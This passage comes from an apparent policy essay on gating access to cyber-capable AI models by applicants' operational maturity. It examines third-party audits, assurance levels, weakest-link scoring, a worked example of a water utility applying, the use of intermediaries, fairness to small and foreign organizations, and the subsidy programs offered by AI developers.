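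The audit in the first row prevents 16 cases of mishandling but loses the benefit of 98 good users. Leaving aside the cost of the audit itself, it does more good than harm if the average mishandler would cause at least six times as much harm as the average good user would bring benefit (98 divided by 16). A model that could cause a disaster in the wrong hands easily meets that condition, but one that mostly helps hospitals repair their software may not.

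The fall from 2% to 0.45% probably overstates the protection against theft. Accidents happen at each organization separately, so an audit that removes four-fifths of the careless organizations should remove roughly four-fifths of the accidents they would have caused. A thief, however, needs only one careless organization. Finding one is harder when there are four instead of 20, but a patient thief who tries many organizations may well succeed.

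### When the applicant chooses the auditor

The 80% in the example depends on the auditor wanting to find problems. The Indian state of Gujarat used to require its more polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there with 473 factories. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

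Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If an audit of AI customers did equally badly, it would catch two or three of the 20 mishandlers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Factories then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

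The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of who paid and of the repeat measurements. Emissions, like working logins, also have a true value that a second team can check, but a safety culture doesn't. Still, the auditors in both groups did the same job at the same kinds of factory, so one group was honest because of the arrangements it worked under.

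Information security certification mostly works like Gujarat's old system, in which the applicant chooses and pays the auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells software for getting certified, of inventing evidence of security controls, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and sending customers to firms that signed whatever they received (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and that companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable.

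Delve disputes the accusations. It attributes the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. But if honest reports about different companies can look nearly the same, a reviewer at Anthropic has little chance of spotting a false report in an application without knowing something about the firm that signed it.

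The obvious remedy is to accredit the auditors, and the Defense Department tried it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) found that the department had not carried out its own authorization process effectively. The audit covered the application files of 11 of the 48 assessment organizations then authorized. According to ExecutiveGov, the problems included unsigned codes of conduct and unverified professional certificates. Neither lapse proves that an assessor did bad work, but the department had accepted the assessors' paperwork much as it used to accept the contractors'.

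### The week of the inspection and the years after it

Even an honest auditor can see an organization at its best rather than as it usually operates. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, inspects them without warning for about a week. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), Barnett, Olenski and Jena compared Medicare patients admitted during those weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 800 admissions during inspections.

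The effect is small, but it disappeared after the inspectors left and is hard to explain unless staff work differently during inspections. The inspectors were therefore measuring what the hospital could do rather than the care patients usually got during the rest of the year. An organization's ordinary records are better evidence of how it usually operates than an auditor's visit. For example, if an organization didn't close a contractor's account on the day they left in April, it can't correct that for an audit in June without forging the log.

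An audit's finding also becomes less reliable over time. A CMMC assessment would have been valid for three years. Suppose that, with or without an audit, one in every thousand well-run organizations starts mishandling models each month, and that none recovers. After three years, about 31 of the 882 well-run organizations admitted in the earlier example will have become mishandlers. Together with the four that the audit missed, they make up 4.0% of the organizations with access, compared with 5.5% if there had been no audit. The audit therefore reduces the share of mishandlers by more than three-quarters on the day of admission, but by just over a quarter by the time the certificate expires.

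CMMC's yearly affirmations were supposed to limit this decay, but they are the same kind of evidence that failed at MORSECORP. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September 2026 that the program should rely less on point-in-time assessments, SC Media reported.

Standards also go out of date. CMMC still uses the second revision of NIST's requirements, from 2020, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Officials told GAO that after a rule change, it could take up to a year just to update the assessors' training and exams. If a standard for handling AI agents were updated this slowly, several new models would come out before any auditor was qualified to apply it.

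### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that train the most capable models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the company. A higher level means readers can have more confidence in the auditor's conclusions.

- At Level 1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best that anyone does now, and as a starting point for all frontier AI.
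- At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At Level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted. Neither the technology nor the institutions for this exist yet.
- At Level 4, also out of reach for now, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result.

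Gujarat's factories show why it helps to grade an audit separately from the organization it covers. A pass meant different things under the two audit systems, and a reader of the certificate could not have told which system had produced it. An AI developer could grade its customers' audits too, for example by treating a SOC 2 report on a different department as low assurance about the team that will use the model, however good the company's controls are elsewhere.

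Much of the rest of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues would also apply to deployers. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a hospital, one condition might be that the same team uses the model on the same network. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and continuously monitor settings that change quickly. They would also review a company again after a serious incident or a major release. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. An independent body, modeled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies, would oversee the auditors.

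Other parts of a developer audit don't fit a customer such as a hospital. An auditor of a developer examines the inside of a model, how the company trained it and how it divided up its computing power, and a hospital has none of these. The hospital's auditor would look at who can log in, what the agent has permission to do and who stops it when something goes wrong. Numbers matter too. The few leading developers can each afford weeks of an expert team's time, but customers may number in the thousands, and the shortage of auditors that stalled CMMC would return if each customer needed an audit that long.

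Deployers are easier to audit than developers in one respect. The developer can check most customers' claims against its own traffic logs, whereas an auditor who suspects a developer of hiding something has few independent records to compare with its account. If a company says that nine people use the model during office hours, but the log shows constant traffic at 3 a.m. from several countries, the developer can tell without a site visit that something needs explaining. Some of what Brundage and colleagues hope for at the higher levels might therefore be possible for customers sooner than for developers.

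Their proposal is supported by experience in other industries, but no one has shown that companies with a Level 2 audit have fewer incidents than companies with a Level 1 audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that auditors of AI still lack standard tools and measures. Two auditors might therefore disagree about the same hospital, as raters using a general scale did about surgeons, and at least one of them would be making a poor prediction.

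### Learning whether the audits work

A developer is well placed to test whether audits predict safe handling. It could record each applicant's audit results on admission and compare them six months later with the organization's stolen keys, blocked requests and accidents. If organizations that had promptly closed every old account had a third as many thefts as the others, the developer could replace the invented figures with a measured one.

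A developer that refuses everyone who fails the audit never sees how they would have behaved, just as the FDA never saw uncertified hospitals give CAR-T therapy. It can compare organizations that passed easily with those that barely passed, but it can't tell how many it wrongly rejected, which was 98 in the example. To find out, it would have to admit a random selection of applicants that failed, perhaps giving them a weaker model and monitoring them more closely. That would mean deliberately taking some risk with organizations it has reason to doubt, but it would also be the first direct test of the premise. With a weaker model, the developer could run the test before much depended on the result.

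## How could a gate based on operational maturity be designed?

Several proposals published in 2026 contain parts of such a gate. Most would check who an applicant is and what it wants the model for, but only one or two look closely at how the applicant is run.

### What the published proposals would examine

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, sorts tools such as protein designers into four levels of risk. The lowest level includes a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact, which anyone may download. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data.

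The form of access also affects how closely the provider checks a user. Somebody who wants to download a level 3 tool has to be identifiable, have a legitimate affiliation and give a reason for needing it. If the tool runs on the provider's servers instead, the provider can watch how people use it, so the requirement drops by one level and users don't have to give a reason.

NTI's level 2 checks require little more than a working email address and an affiliation. Level 3 adds a government ID or a video call, and signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. Level 4 adds evidence of a real project, such as a grant. These checks test identity and purpose. The closest to a test of process is an optional check that the user's institution supports or oversees the project. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask for more when an order looks dangerous, including a signature from the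 institution's biosafety officer.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vet the scientists who want access. A scientist applies through their employer, which vouches for them, and the provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. The provider also screens the model's outputs and monitors each user's behavior over time. When deciding whether to trust an institution, the provider may consider whether it has a biosafety committee and whether it has complied with rules in the past. The compliance record is some evidence about the institution's processes, but the existence of a committee doesn't show how well it works.

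Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital list five questions that any public scheme should answer: who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates, and who defines the rules. They would base eligibility largely on how much harm would follow if an organization were disrupted, so an important but badly run organization could qualify. Participants would have to practice "secure handling", but the proposal gives no way to check that they do.

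*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the proposal that comes closest to examining processes. It was written for RUSI, a British defense think tank, with support from Google, and concerns outside evaluators who test closed models. A matrix rates how much each kind of access adds to each danger. For example, the ability to change a model's weights rates high for tampering, while ordinary queries rate medium for stolen credentials. Hurel and colleagues then list controls, including a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before it gets access, hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, and procedures for people who leave. They call the problem of Hospital B's departed contractor "access persistence". The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They don't say what the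 security assessment should contain or what would make an evaluator fail it.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes automating the decision to authorise a deployment, meaning a model together with its data, permitted actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and purpose. Each deployment is scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. If the scores are high enough, the system issues a signed certificate that an insurer's or regulator's software can read. The control and auditability scores concern processes, since they depend on whether people can stop the system and whether its logs are complete.

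Saparning's formula oddly approves a deployment only if the risk score is *above* a threshold, so a high score presumably has to mean low risk. A more serious weakness is that the certificates don't show whether the evidence behind them is true. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the supporting documents, which reveals any later change to them but would not have exposed MORSECORP's false score of 104.

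### Levels and required processes

A developer could combine NTI's levels with RUSI's controls. It might begin with four levels:

1. The model has all its safeguards on. Customers need only an ordinary account.
2. The developer has relaxed some safeguards for defensive work on files, such as searching code for flaws.
3. The model can write working attacks or act on live systems.
4. A thief who had the model for a day could cause a disaster.

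As in NTI's framework, the level would depend partly on the form of access. A model that can send commands to a water pump would be at level 3, but the same model would be at level 2 if it could read only a copy of the pump's settings and could not write attacks.

The developer then decides which processes to require at each level. The FDA has to tie each of its strictest conditions to a specific risk, and doing the same for each required process would keep the list short.

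| Process | Required from | Harm it limits | How the developer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has their own login and a hardware key | Level 2 | Theft | Login software enforces it |
| Access ends the day somebody leaves | Level 2 | Theft, insiders | Sample of past departures |
| Somebody who can stop the model is on duty whenever it runs | Level 2 | Accidents | Unannounced call |
| The model can reach only the agreed systems | Level 3 | Accidents | Connection test before each session |
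| Somebody reads the log while the model works | Level 3 | Accidents, insiders | Planted alert, timed response |
| The organization guards its list of flaws and works through it | Level 3 | Theft of the list | Dates of earlier fixes |
| Users pass background checks, and two people approve each attack | Level 4 | Insiders | Vetting records, approval software |

The requirements are cumulative, so an applicant at level 3 must meet the first six. The list is my illustration, and a developer with real incident data should change it.

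### Choosing evidence

Much of this evidence takes little work to gather if the developer chooses which records to look at. In the earlier example, two hospitals each lost 200 staff in a year, and one closed 198 of their accounts on time while the other closed 120. The developer could pick ten of the departed staff at random from each hospital's payroll records and ask when each account was closed. If it fails any hospital with two or more late closures among the ten, it will catch the worse hospital about 96% of the time and wrongly fail the better one about once in 440 times.

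The developer can do this by video call in an afternoon. It would need professional assessors, who can be in short supply, only at level 4. At that level, the developer should assign the auditor itself and pay from a common fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did. The sample depends on honest payroll records, so a hospital that forged them would pass.

If software can enforce a requirement, the developer doesn't need to ask the customer about it. For example, the developer doesn't know when someone leaves the customer's organization, but it could make every login expire after seven days unless a manager renews it, following the suggestion by Hurel and colleagues that credentials expire automatically. If the manager forgot about a contractor, the account would then close instead of staying open. A contractor who left on a random day would keep access for three and a half days on average and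 seven at most. This safeguard wouldn't work if the manager renewed the whole list every week without reading it. The developer could reduce that risk by asking about anyone who had not logged in for a month.

### After admission

Monitoring tests whether an organization does what it said it would. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a user who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes but whose designs resemble viral proteins. A vaccine researcher might produce the same designs for good reason, so the mismatch with the declared purpose, rather than the designs alone, should prompt a review. A developer could likewise use its traffic logs to check what a customer said about its own operations.

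Customers should also have to report incidents, including near misses, within a day. An organization that expects to lose access for reporting a stolen key has a good reason to keep quiet, so the developer could promise to end access for hiding an incident but never for a prompt report alone. By contrast, institutions in *Know Your Scientist* can lose access for repeatedly vouching for users who cause trouble. That encourages careful vetting but may discourage a university from reporting its third bad user.

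Renewal should happen on a regular schedule and also after changes, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of developers. The planted alert and the connection test take little enough effort to repeat every three months, and sooner after a change. The developer could test applicants less often once they have passed several times without trouble, which would give organizations a reason to stay well run.

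Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the case before the provider suspends or revokes access. I think revocation should require that review but suspension shouldn't. Human review permits what OpenAI's staff did when they let the tests continue after the June 27 alert. Software should pause the affected login at once, and a person should then decide within hours whether to restore it. Customers already under attack when their login is paused could get a supervised session with the developer's staff.

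Feldman and colleagues also propose that providers share a list of the users and institutions they have cut off, so that anyone who loses access can't move to a competitor. The list would make revocation a far stronger deterrent. But one provider's mistake would also exclude an organization everywhere, and the framework leaves the appeals process to each provider. Providers should give an organization a chance to appeal before adding it to the list.

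### Appeals and an end date

Anthropic lets an organization that fails apply again after only seven days, and advises it to do so if it has stronger evidence. It has also published general reasons for refusals, including the kind of work an organization does and the risk that somebody diverts the model's capabilities. Because reapplying to the same company is not an appeal, a refused applicant should also get a written explanation of which process it failed and on what evidence, a deadline for the answer, and a review by somebody who took no part in the decision.

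A weakest-link gate makes refusal letters easier to write because each refusal has a specific cause. An applicant can dispute or fix a finding such as "Nobody answered when we called at 2 p.m. on Tuesday."

Finally, the developer should announce in advance what would end the gate, since it won't have the eight years that the FDA took with CAR-T. It could commit to lifting the conditions on a model when one of these things happens:

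- An open-weight model matches it on a named test of dangerous ability.
- Organizations that failed the checks, and that the developer admitted at random to learn from them, turn out to have no more incidents than those that passed.
- Six months pass and the developer has not published evidence for keeping the conditions.

The six-month limit matters most, because the gate ends unless the developer acts to keep it. Conditions that prevent accidents and are little trouble for customers, such as logins that expire, could remain as ordinary product settings.

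### A points score or a weakest link

Suppose a freight company applies at level 3. An assessor reads its written procedures, which are thorough, and scores each of the six required processes from 0 to 100. The company gets 20 for logins because all its dispatchers share one password. It gets 90, 95, 80, 90 and 95 for the other five.

Under a points score with a pass mark of 70, the company gets access because its average is 78. It would get access even with a zero for logins, which would lower the average only to 75. Under a weakest-link rule that requires at least 60 for every process, the company fails on logins until it gives each dispatcher a separate account.

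The weakest-link rule fits the danger better, since a good incident plan doesn't stop a thief who has the shared password. Giving logins more weight in a points system would only partly solve the problem. In this case, the company would fail only if logins had more than 28.6% of the total weight. At most three of the six processes could have that much weight at once, so there would always be at least three whose weaknesses good paperwork elsewhere could offset.

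Saparning makes weakest-link scoring the default for high-risk uses and permits weighted scores for low-risk administrative ones. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) argue for the same kind of rule when a developer decides whether to release its own model, with pass-or-fail limits that the developer cannot trade away under commercial pressure.

The rule rejects more sound applicants as the list of checks grows. If each check wrongly fails a sound applicant 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, six checks will wrongly fail 26% of sound applicants, and twelve will fail 46%. Letting applicants retake a failed check lowers the figure for six checks to about 1.5%, but it also gives careless organizations another chance. If one test catches a bad process 90% of the time, requiring two failures catches it 81% of the time. I would accept that trade-off at levels 2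 and 3.

Saparning would make the rule even stricter for safety-critical uses by requiring the low end of each score's margin of error to pass. This is sensible for a power company with thousands of records, but hard on a small organization whose scores are uncertain because it has had few events to record.

Points are still useful once an applicant has met every essential requirement. A developer with 500 qualified applicants and room for 100 could use a score, perhaps based on how quickly each applicant fixes flaws, to decide who gets access first.

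### A water utility applies

American water systems need the help. *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System*, in the trade publication Water Online, refers to what may be the most widespread cyberattack ever made on them by a foreign state. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of industrial water controllers are open to the internet. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realizing.

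A regional utility with six technical staff might ask for a model that can find flaws in the controllers that run its pumps and add chlorine to the water. It wants the model to test the live equipment, which puts the application at level 3.

| Process | What the developer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own login and hardware key | The night shift shares one login | Fails, but can be fixed in a week |
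| Access ends on departure | Two departures in three years, both handled the same day | Too few to judge |
| Somebody on duty to stop the model | One manager, on weekdays | Passes for weekday sessions |
| Model reaches only agreed systems | The test finds a modem that a contractor attached to a pump controller | Fails |
| Somebody reads the log | An engineer can spare two hours a day | Passes for short sessions |
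| List of flaws guarded and worked through | Office computers patched monthly, some controllers never | Fails in part |

Small organizations are hard to assess because they have so few departures to judge by. A utility that was late to revoke access 40% of the time would still have had a 36% chance of revoking it on time after both of these departures. The developer shouldn't hold the lack of data against the applicant, and it doesn't need to, because logins that expire every week limit how long former staff keep access, even when the applicant has no track record.

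Nobody at the utility knew about the modem, however, so nobody could have truthfully attested to it, and the model's work might reach equipment outside the agreed limits because of it. The utility also has no spare controller to practice on. Old controllers can freeze when they receive an unexpected message, and one that froze here might be dosing chlorine. The utility therefore fails under the weakest-link rule.

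The developer could refuse the utility access to the model. The utility would lose less than it seems, because the check has already found a modem that attackers could exploit without an advanced model, and the utility can unplug it the same day. But the utility would get no help with the flaws it doesn't know about, and it might download an open-weight model and use that on the pumps instead.

The developer could offer provisional level 2 access for 60 days. The utility would copy the controllers' programs and settings onto a separate computer, where the model would examine them. The model would have no access to the pumps and could not write attacks. Two named engineers would use it with hardware keys, and the developer's software would restrict them to weekday hours. This suits what the utility can do now, and it can apply for more access when it has fixed its network. The model would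 miss flaws that appear only when the equipment is running. The utility would also have to guard a list of weaknesses, many of which may have no patch. It would have to isolate the controllers that can't be patched from the rest of the network, which takes skill and time that six people may not have.

**A qualified intermediary.** A specialist organization that has passed at level 3 could run the model for the utility, test a spare controller in its own laboratory and send back a finished report, as in Anthropic's managed-service route. It could also help with the repairs. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) likewise calls for stronger defenses at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

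Possible intermediaries already exist. DEF CON Franklin, a civil-society initiative that grew out of a hackers' conference, has launched a Water Watch Center with the National Rural Water Association. A new group was helping utilities in 26 states get free cybersecurity support (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). In Texas, a six-month pilot gives utilities free AI tools, outside experts and red teams (Abdullahi, 2026, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*). It is unclear whether any of these groups would pass at level 3.

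An intermediary also concentrates the risk. Suppose 50 weak utilities each have a 5% chance a year of losing their access and their list of flaws to a thief, so that thieves get an average of 2.5 lists a year. If one strong intermediary with a 0.5% chance a year holds all 50 lists, the average falls to 0.25. But a theft, expected about once in 200 years, would then expose all 50 lists at once. The intermediary is the better choice unless losing 50 lists at once is more than ten times as bad as losing them one by one. It could reduce the number of lists at risk by deleting each one after delivery.

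For this utility, I would choose the intermediary for anything that touches live equipment, and provisional access for the copies in the meantime. A lack of funding may rule out that plan. Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reported that DEF CON Franklin was looking for philanthropic grants and that its founder thought the federal government would ultimately have to step in. If the intermediary has a two-year waiting list, only provisional access would help soon.

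### When a customer has customers

The hardest case is a deployer that passes the model on to its customers. Suppose a software company passes every check at level 3, builds the model into a security product and sells it to 200 businesses that nobody has examined. If 2% of such businesses would mishandle the model, the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 98%.

Responsibility gets harder to trace along such a chain. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026), a theoretical paper on outside suppliers, describes how a customer's trust, data and tasks pass to a company, then to its vendors and their suppliers. According to the paper, accountability and the burden of repairing trust return to the company the customer knows. For a restricted model, the software company could have to answer for a breach at a business whose logins it has never seen.

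The developer can forbid passing the model on. For downloaded tools at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello recommend putting this ban in license terms that require a real signature instead of a click. Alternatively, they recommend hosting that makes copying technically difficult. A ban is simple, but it would rule out products that small organizations need because they have no security team.

Alternatively, the software company could vet its own customers and answer for them. *Know Your Scientist* describes a version of this in which an institution sponsors an outside researcher and loses standing if the researcher misuses the tool. A software company's judgment deserves less trust than a university's, because the company earns money from every customer it approves, while a university sponsors a few visitors and earns little from them.

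A better rule would depend on what the final customer can make the model do. If the customer receives only a finished report, the developer needs to examine only the company that runs the model. If the customer can give the model instructions, the customer should pass the same gate as a direct applicant. Anthropic already does something like this for some apps built on Claude. The app's user follows a link to Anthropic's portal and applies there, so Anthropic makes the decision instead of the app's maker. Each request should then carry a code identifying the customer it came from. Otherwise, a developer that sees an attack in progress has to cut off all 200 businesses to stop one.

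Finished reports need another check, because a report that helps a water utility fix flaws in its system could also help someone else attack it. Anthropic limits managed services to code and systems that the client owns or operates, and the intermediary has to establish that the client does before it starts work. This is easy for a water utility, whose pumps are at a known address. When a client only claims to own the code it uploads, the intermediary faces the same problem OpenAI described with "my code", but without OpenAI's records of what else the client has asked for.

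## Who is shut out, and who should decide?

The regional water utility failed the gate because of a modem that nobody knew about and that an attacker could have used. An organization with weak processes is often easy to attack, so it has a lot to gain from a model that finds its flaws. Proving maturity takes money and staff time, which such an organization usually lacks. A gate based on maturity therefore risks giving the best defensive tools to organizations that already defend themselves well.

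Tisdale (2026), in *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, made a similar argument about federal grants to a House subcommittee in May. Tisdale, who worked on cybersecurity at the White House, uses the term "cyber poverty line" for the level below which an organization can't afford basic protection. In most rural water systems, one person operates the plant, drives, reads the meters and handles the phone calls. Competitive grant programs favor towns with professional grant writers, and Tisdale calls funding that leaves out the utilities at highest risk "a sorting mechanism". Requiring certificates for access to powerful AI would sort applicants in much the same way.

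The comparison with grants is limited because a town that loses control of a restricted model may hurt strangers, while a town that wastes a grant mostly hurts itself. Congress can hand out grants according to need, but a developer also has to consider what a thief could do with the town's login.

### Small organizations and weak ones

Most small public bodies have few people to spare for security. Over 80% of US state, local, tribal and territorial governments have fewer than five employees dedicated to it (Security Today, *Report Reveals Local Governments Face Surge in Ransomware Attacks with Minimal Resources*, 2025). In a survey of 187 leaders of hospitals with fewer than 150 beds, 59% said their hospitals had no dedicated round-the-clock monitoring (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cybersecurity takes back seat at rural hospitals facing Medicaid cuts*). A consultant told TechTarget that rural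 hospitals have "two to five people doing the work of 20".

The first figure comes from KnowBe4, a security company, and the consultant also sells help. But Hinchman, a GAO director with nothing to sell, told the same subcommittee that water systems struggle with staff shortages and old equipment, and that many neglect basics such as changing default passwords (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2026).

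Some controls require more people than a small organization has. A water system with one operator can't have two people approve each simulated attack, however careful the operator is. More funding won't fix this quickly, because rural security jobs take roughly 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs, according to Tisdale's figures.

Attackers do reach small water systems. Tisdale describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent at least nine months undetected in the water facility of Littleton, Massachusetts, which has fewer than 10,500 residents. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) refers to reported attacks on water systems in at least seven states that month. Nobody has the numbers to tell whether small systems suffer more attacks than large ones because, as Hinchman notes, national rules for reporting incidents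 are still being developed.

Large organizations can be badly run too. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general assessed 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97, which together serve about 26.6 million people. The roughly 40,000 community systems that the agency classes as small serve about 23 million in total. A developer that wanted to protect as many people as possible might start with the 97, most of which could probably afford to fix their problems, but this would not help the residents of a town of 2,000, who have only one water supply.

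### The price of proof

Defense contracting gives the clearest idea of what an outside assessment costs. AI developers don't ask for the Defense Department's certification, but its middle level tests many of the same things, such as logins and network controls. The official estimate for a small company is $104,670 over three years, according to a breakdown by Petronella Technology Group, which sells compliance services. The assessors' fee is $31,234 of that, and the rest is the company's own work in preparing, helping the assessors and affirming each year that it still complies.

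That comes to $34,890 a year. Many local governments spend less than $100,000 a year on cybersecurity and some have no budget for it, according to Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*. The assessment alone would take more than a third of a $100,000 budget and would buy no new protection. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the estimate leaves out the cost of putting the controls in place. The department assumed that contractors had already paid for those, but a town that still relies on a shared password would have to pay for them as well.

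A company's size makes little difference to the cost. The estimate for a larger company is $117,768, about an eighth more than for a small one. The simplest self-assessment costs a small company more than a larger one, nearly $6,000 compared with about $4,000, according to official figures reported by DefenseScoop.

The objection is strongest when proof is expensive. A developer can ask a town when it closed the accounts of ten former employees, and the town can answer in an afternoon. Anthropic's lowest tier currently requires only business verification, a description of the work and attestations, so the cost of proof probably excludes few small organizations. Requiring every applicant to have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report would exclude many more.

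OpenAI has gone furthest in removing the burden. In September it said it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, its lower tier, at half the commercial price. A town hall with one shared password would get the same approval as a state security office with a full staff. This is generous to poor towns and defensible for a tier with modest powers, but it means OpenAI admits governments regardless of how they are run.

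### Applicants outside the United States

A hospital outside the United States may be denied access however mature its operations are. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that restricting access in the name of US national security shuts out every other country. The June restrictions on Mythos and Fable cut off foreign users overnight, and American organizations got Mythos back first. Anthropic also reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government. A European power company that wants to test its grid at that level therefore needs approval from Anthropic, which consults a foreign government on the application.

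However, Anthropic has admitted foreign organizations to Project Glasswing. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company intended to include overseas organizations in later rounds as well. RUSI points out that the White House published its executive order on early government previews of models the same day Anthropic announced the expansion. The timing was a reminder to foreign partners that the US government could take their access away.

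Those left out can go elsewhere. RUSI mentions Singapore's national AI program, which builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and Latin America's own Latam-GPT.

In principle, a gate based on maturity would treat foreign organizations better than one based on nationality, because a hospital in Lyon can close old accounts as promptly as one in Ohio. The evidence would also have to be usable across borders. A connection test works the same way in any country, and ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard, but an unannounced phone call to the Lyon hospital would require someone who speaks French.

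### What the subsidies cover

AI companies have partly answered the fairness objection by offering money and help. The largest offer is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a $1 billion commitment announced on September 3. It covers subsidized access to Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships. The program starts in the United States, and OpenAI wants recipients to use the full commitment within six months.

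| Program | Who can benefit | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Utilities, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support | Six months, US first |
| Anthropic: Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Firms that protect power, water and transport systems | Models, on-site engineers, threat research | Utilities benefit only as those firms' customers |
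| Anthropic: state and local program | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | $15 million in credits, weekly training | Publicly available models only |
| Anthropic: Defender Advantage Fund | Groups that help secure open-source software | $35 million in credits | A few large pilot grants first |
| Anthropic: OSS Scanner | Open-source projects | Free regular scans with suggested fixes | No person checks the reports first |

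Part of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own service rather than cash, and OpenAI sets the full price. OpenAI has not said how it will divide the sum. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

The most useful part for a weak organization may be a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings and security services among state and local bodies. The pilot gives a first group of public bodies and water systems access, guided training and hands-on help, including with deciding which flaws to fix first. OpenAI has also held meetings for utilities, and it reports that those at the second meeting serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* observes that this figure measures who attended.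 A fairly small number of large utilities could account for it, since fewer than a tenth of community water systems serve 84% of all community water system customers.

Anthropic's infrastructure program works through intermediaries, which will look for flaws in their customers' systems and fix them. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners, including Deloitte, Rockwell Automation and the security company Dragos. This suits the utility with the modem, since it would not have to control the model itself. But Sabin reports that it was unclear how the partners would install fixes without interrupting service, and that Anthropic did not say who would pay for the computing. Utilities that can't afford to hire a firm like Deloitte now may still be unable to when the firm uses Mythos.

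According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, a smaller government can apply for up to $100,000 in credits. If every recipient got the maximum, the $15 million would cover 150 governments. The $35 million for open-source software goes to groups that patch widely used projects, automate that work so others can copy it, or try to eliminate whole classes of flaws. These grants can help a small town indirectly because it probably runs some of the same software, but the town still has to install the updates.

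Credits make a model affordable, but none of these programs promises to pay for a second operator, a new pump controller or an auditor. Training helps with some of what credits don't cover. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a training program for small utilities in which more than 90% of the 57 people who completed a feedback survey said they understood the basics better. Several had discovered gaps such as outdated password policies. But participants reported these results themselves soon after the course, and the prescribers of fast-acting fentanyl also did well on knowledge surveys.

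Shared services are a better answer to the staffing problem. The Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* says that regional centers are giving small governments affordable monitoring day and night. The Center runs MS-ISAC and wants funding for this work, but the claim is plausible because ten towns can split a night shift that none of them could staff alone. A developer could accept a regional center's night shift as proof that somebody is on duty to stop the model. A town could then qualify for access using the center's processes, and the monitoring would make it safer even if it never used the model.

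Public money for this kind of help is shrinking. Hinchman reports that the Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget request for infrastructure assessments and related work was about 58% of the 2026 level. Small utilities will therefore depend more on the AI companies that also decide whether to give them access.

### When the supplier sets the test

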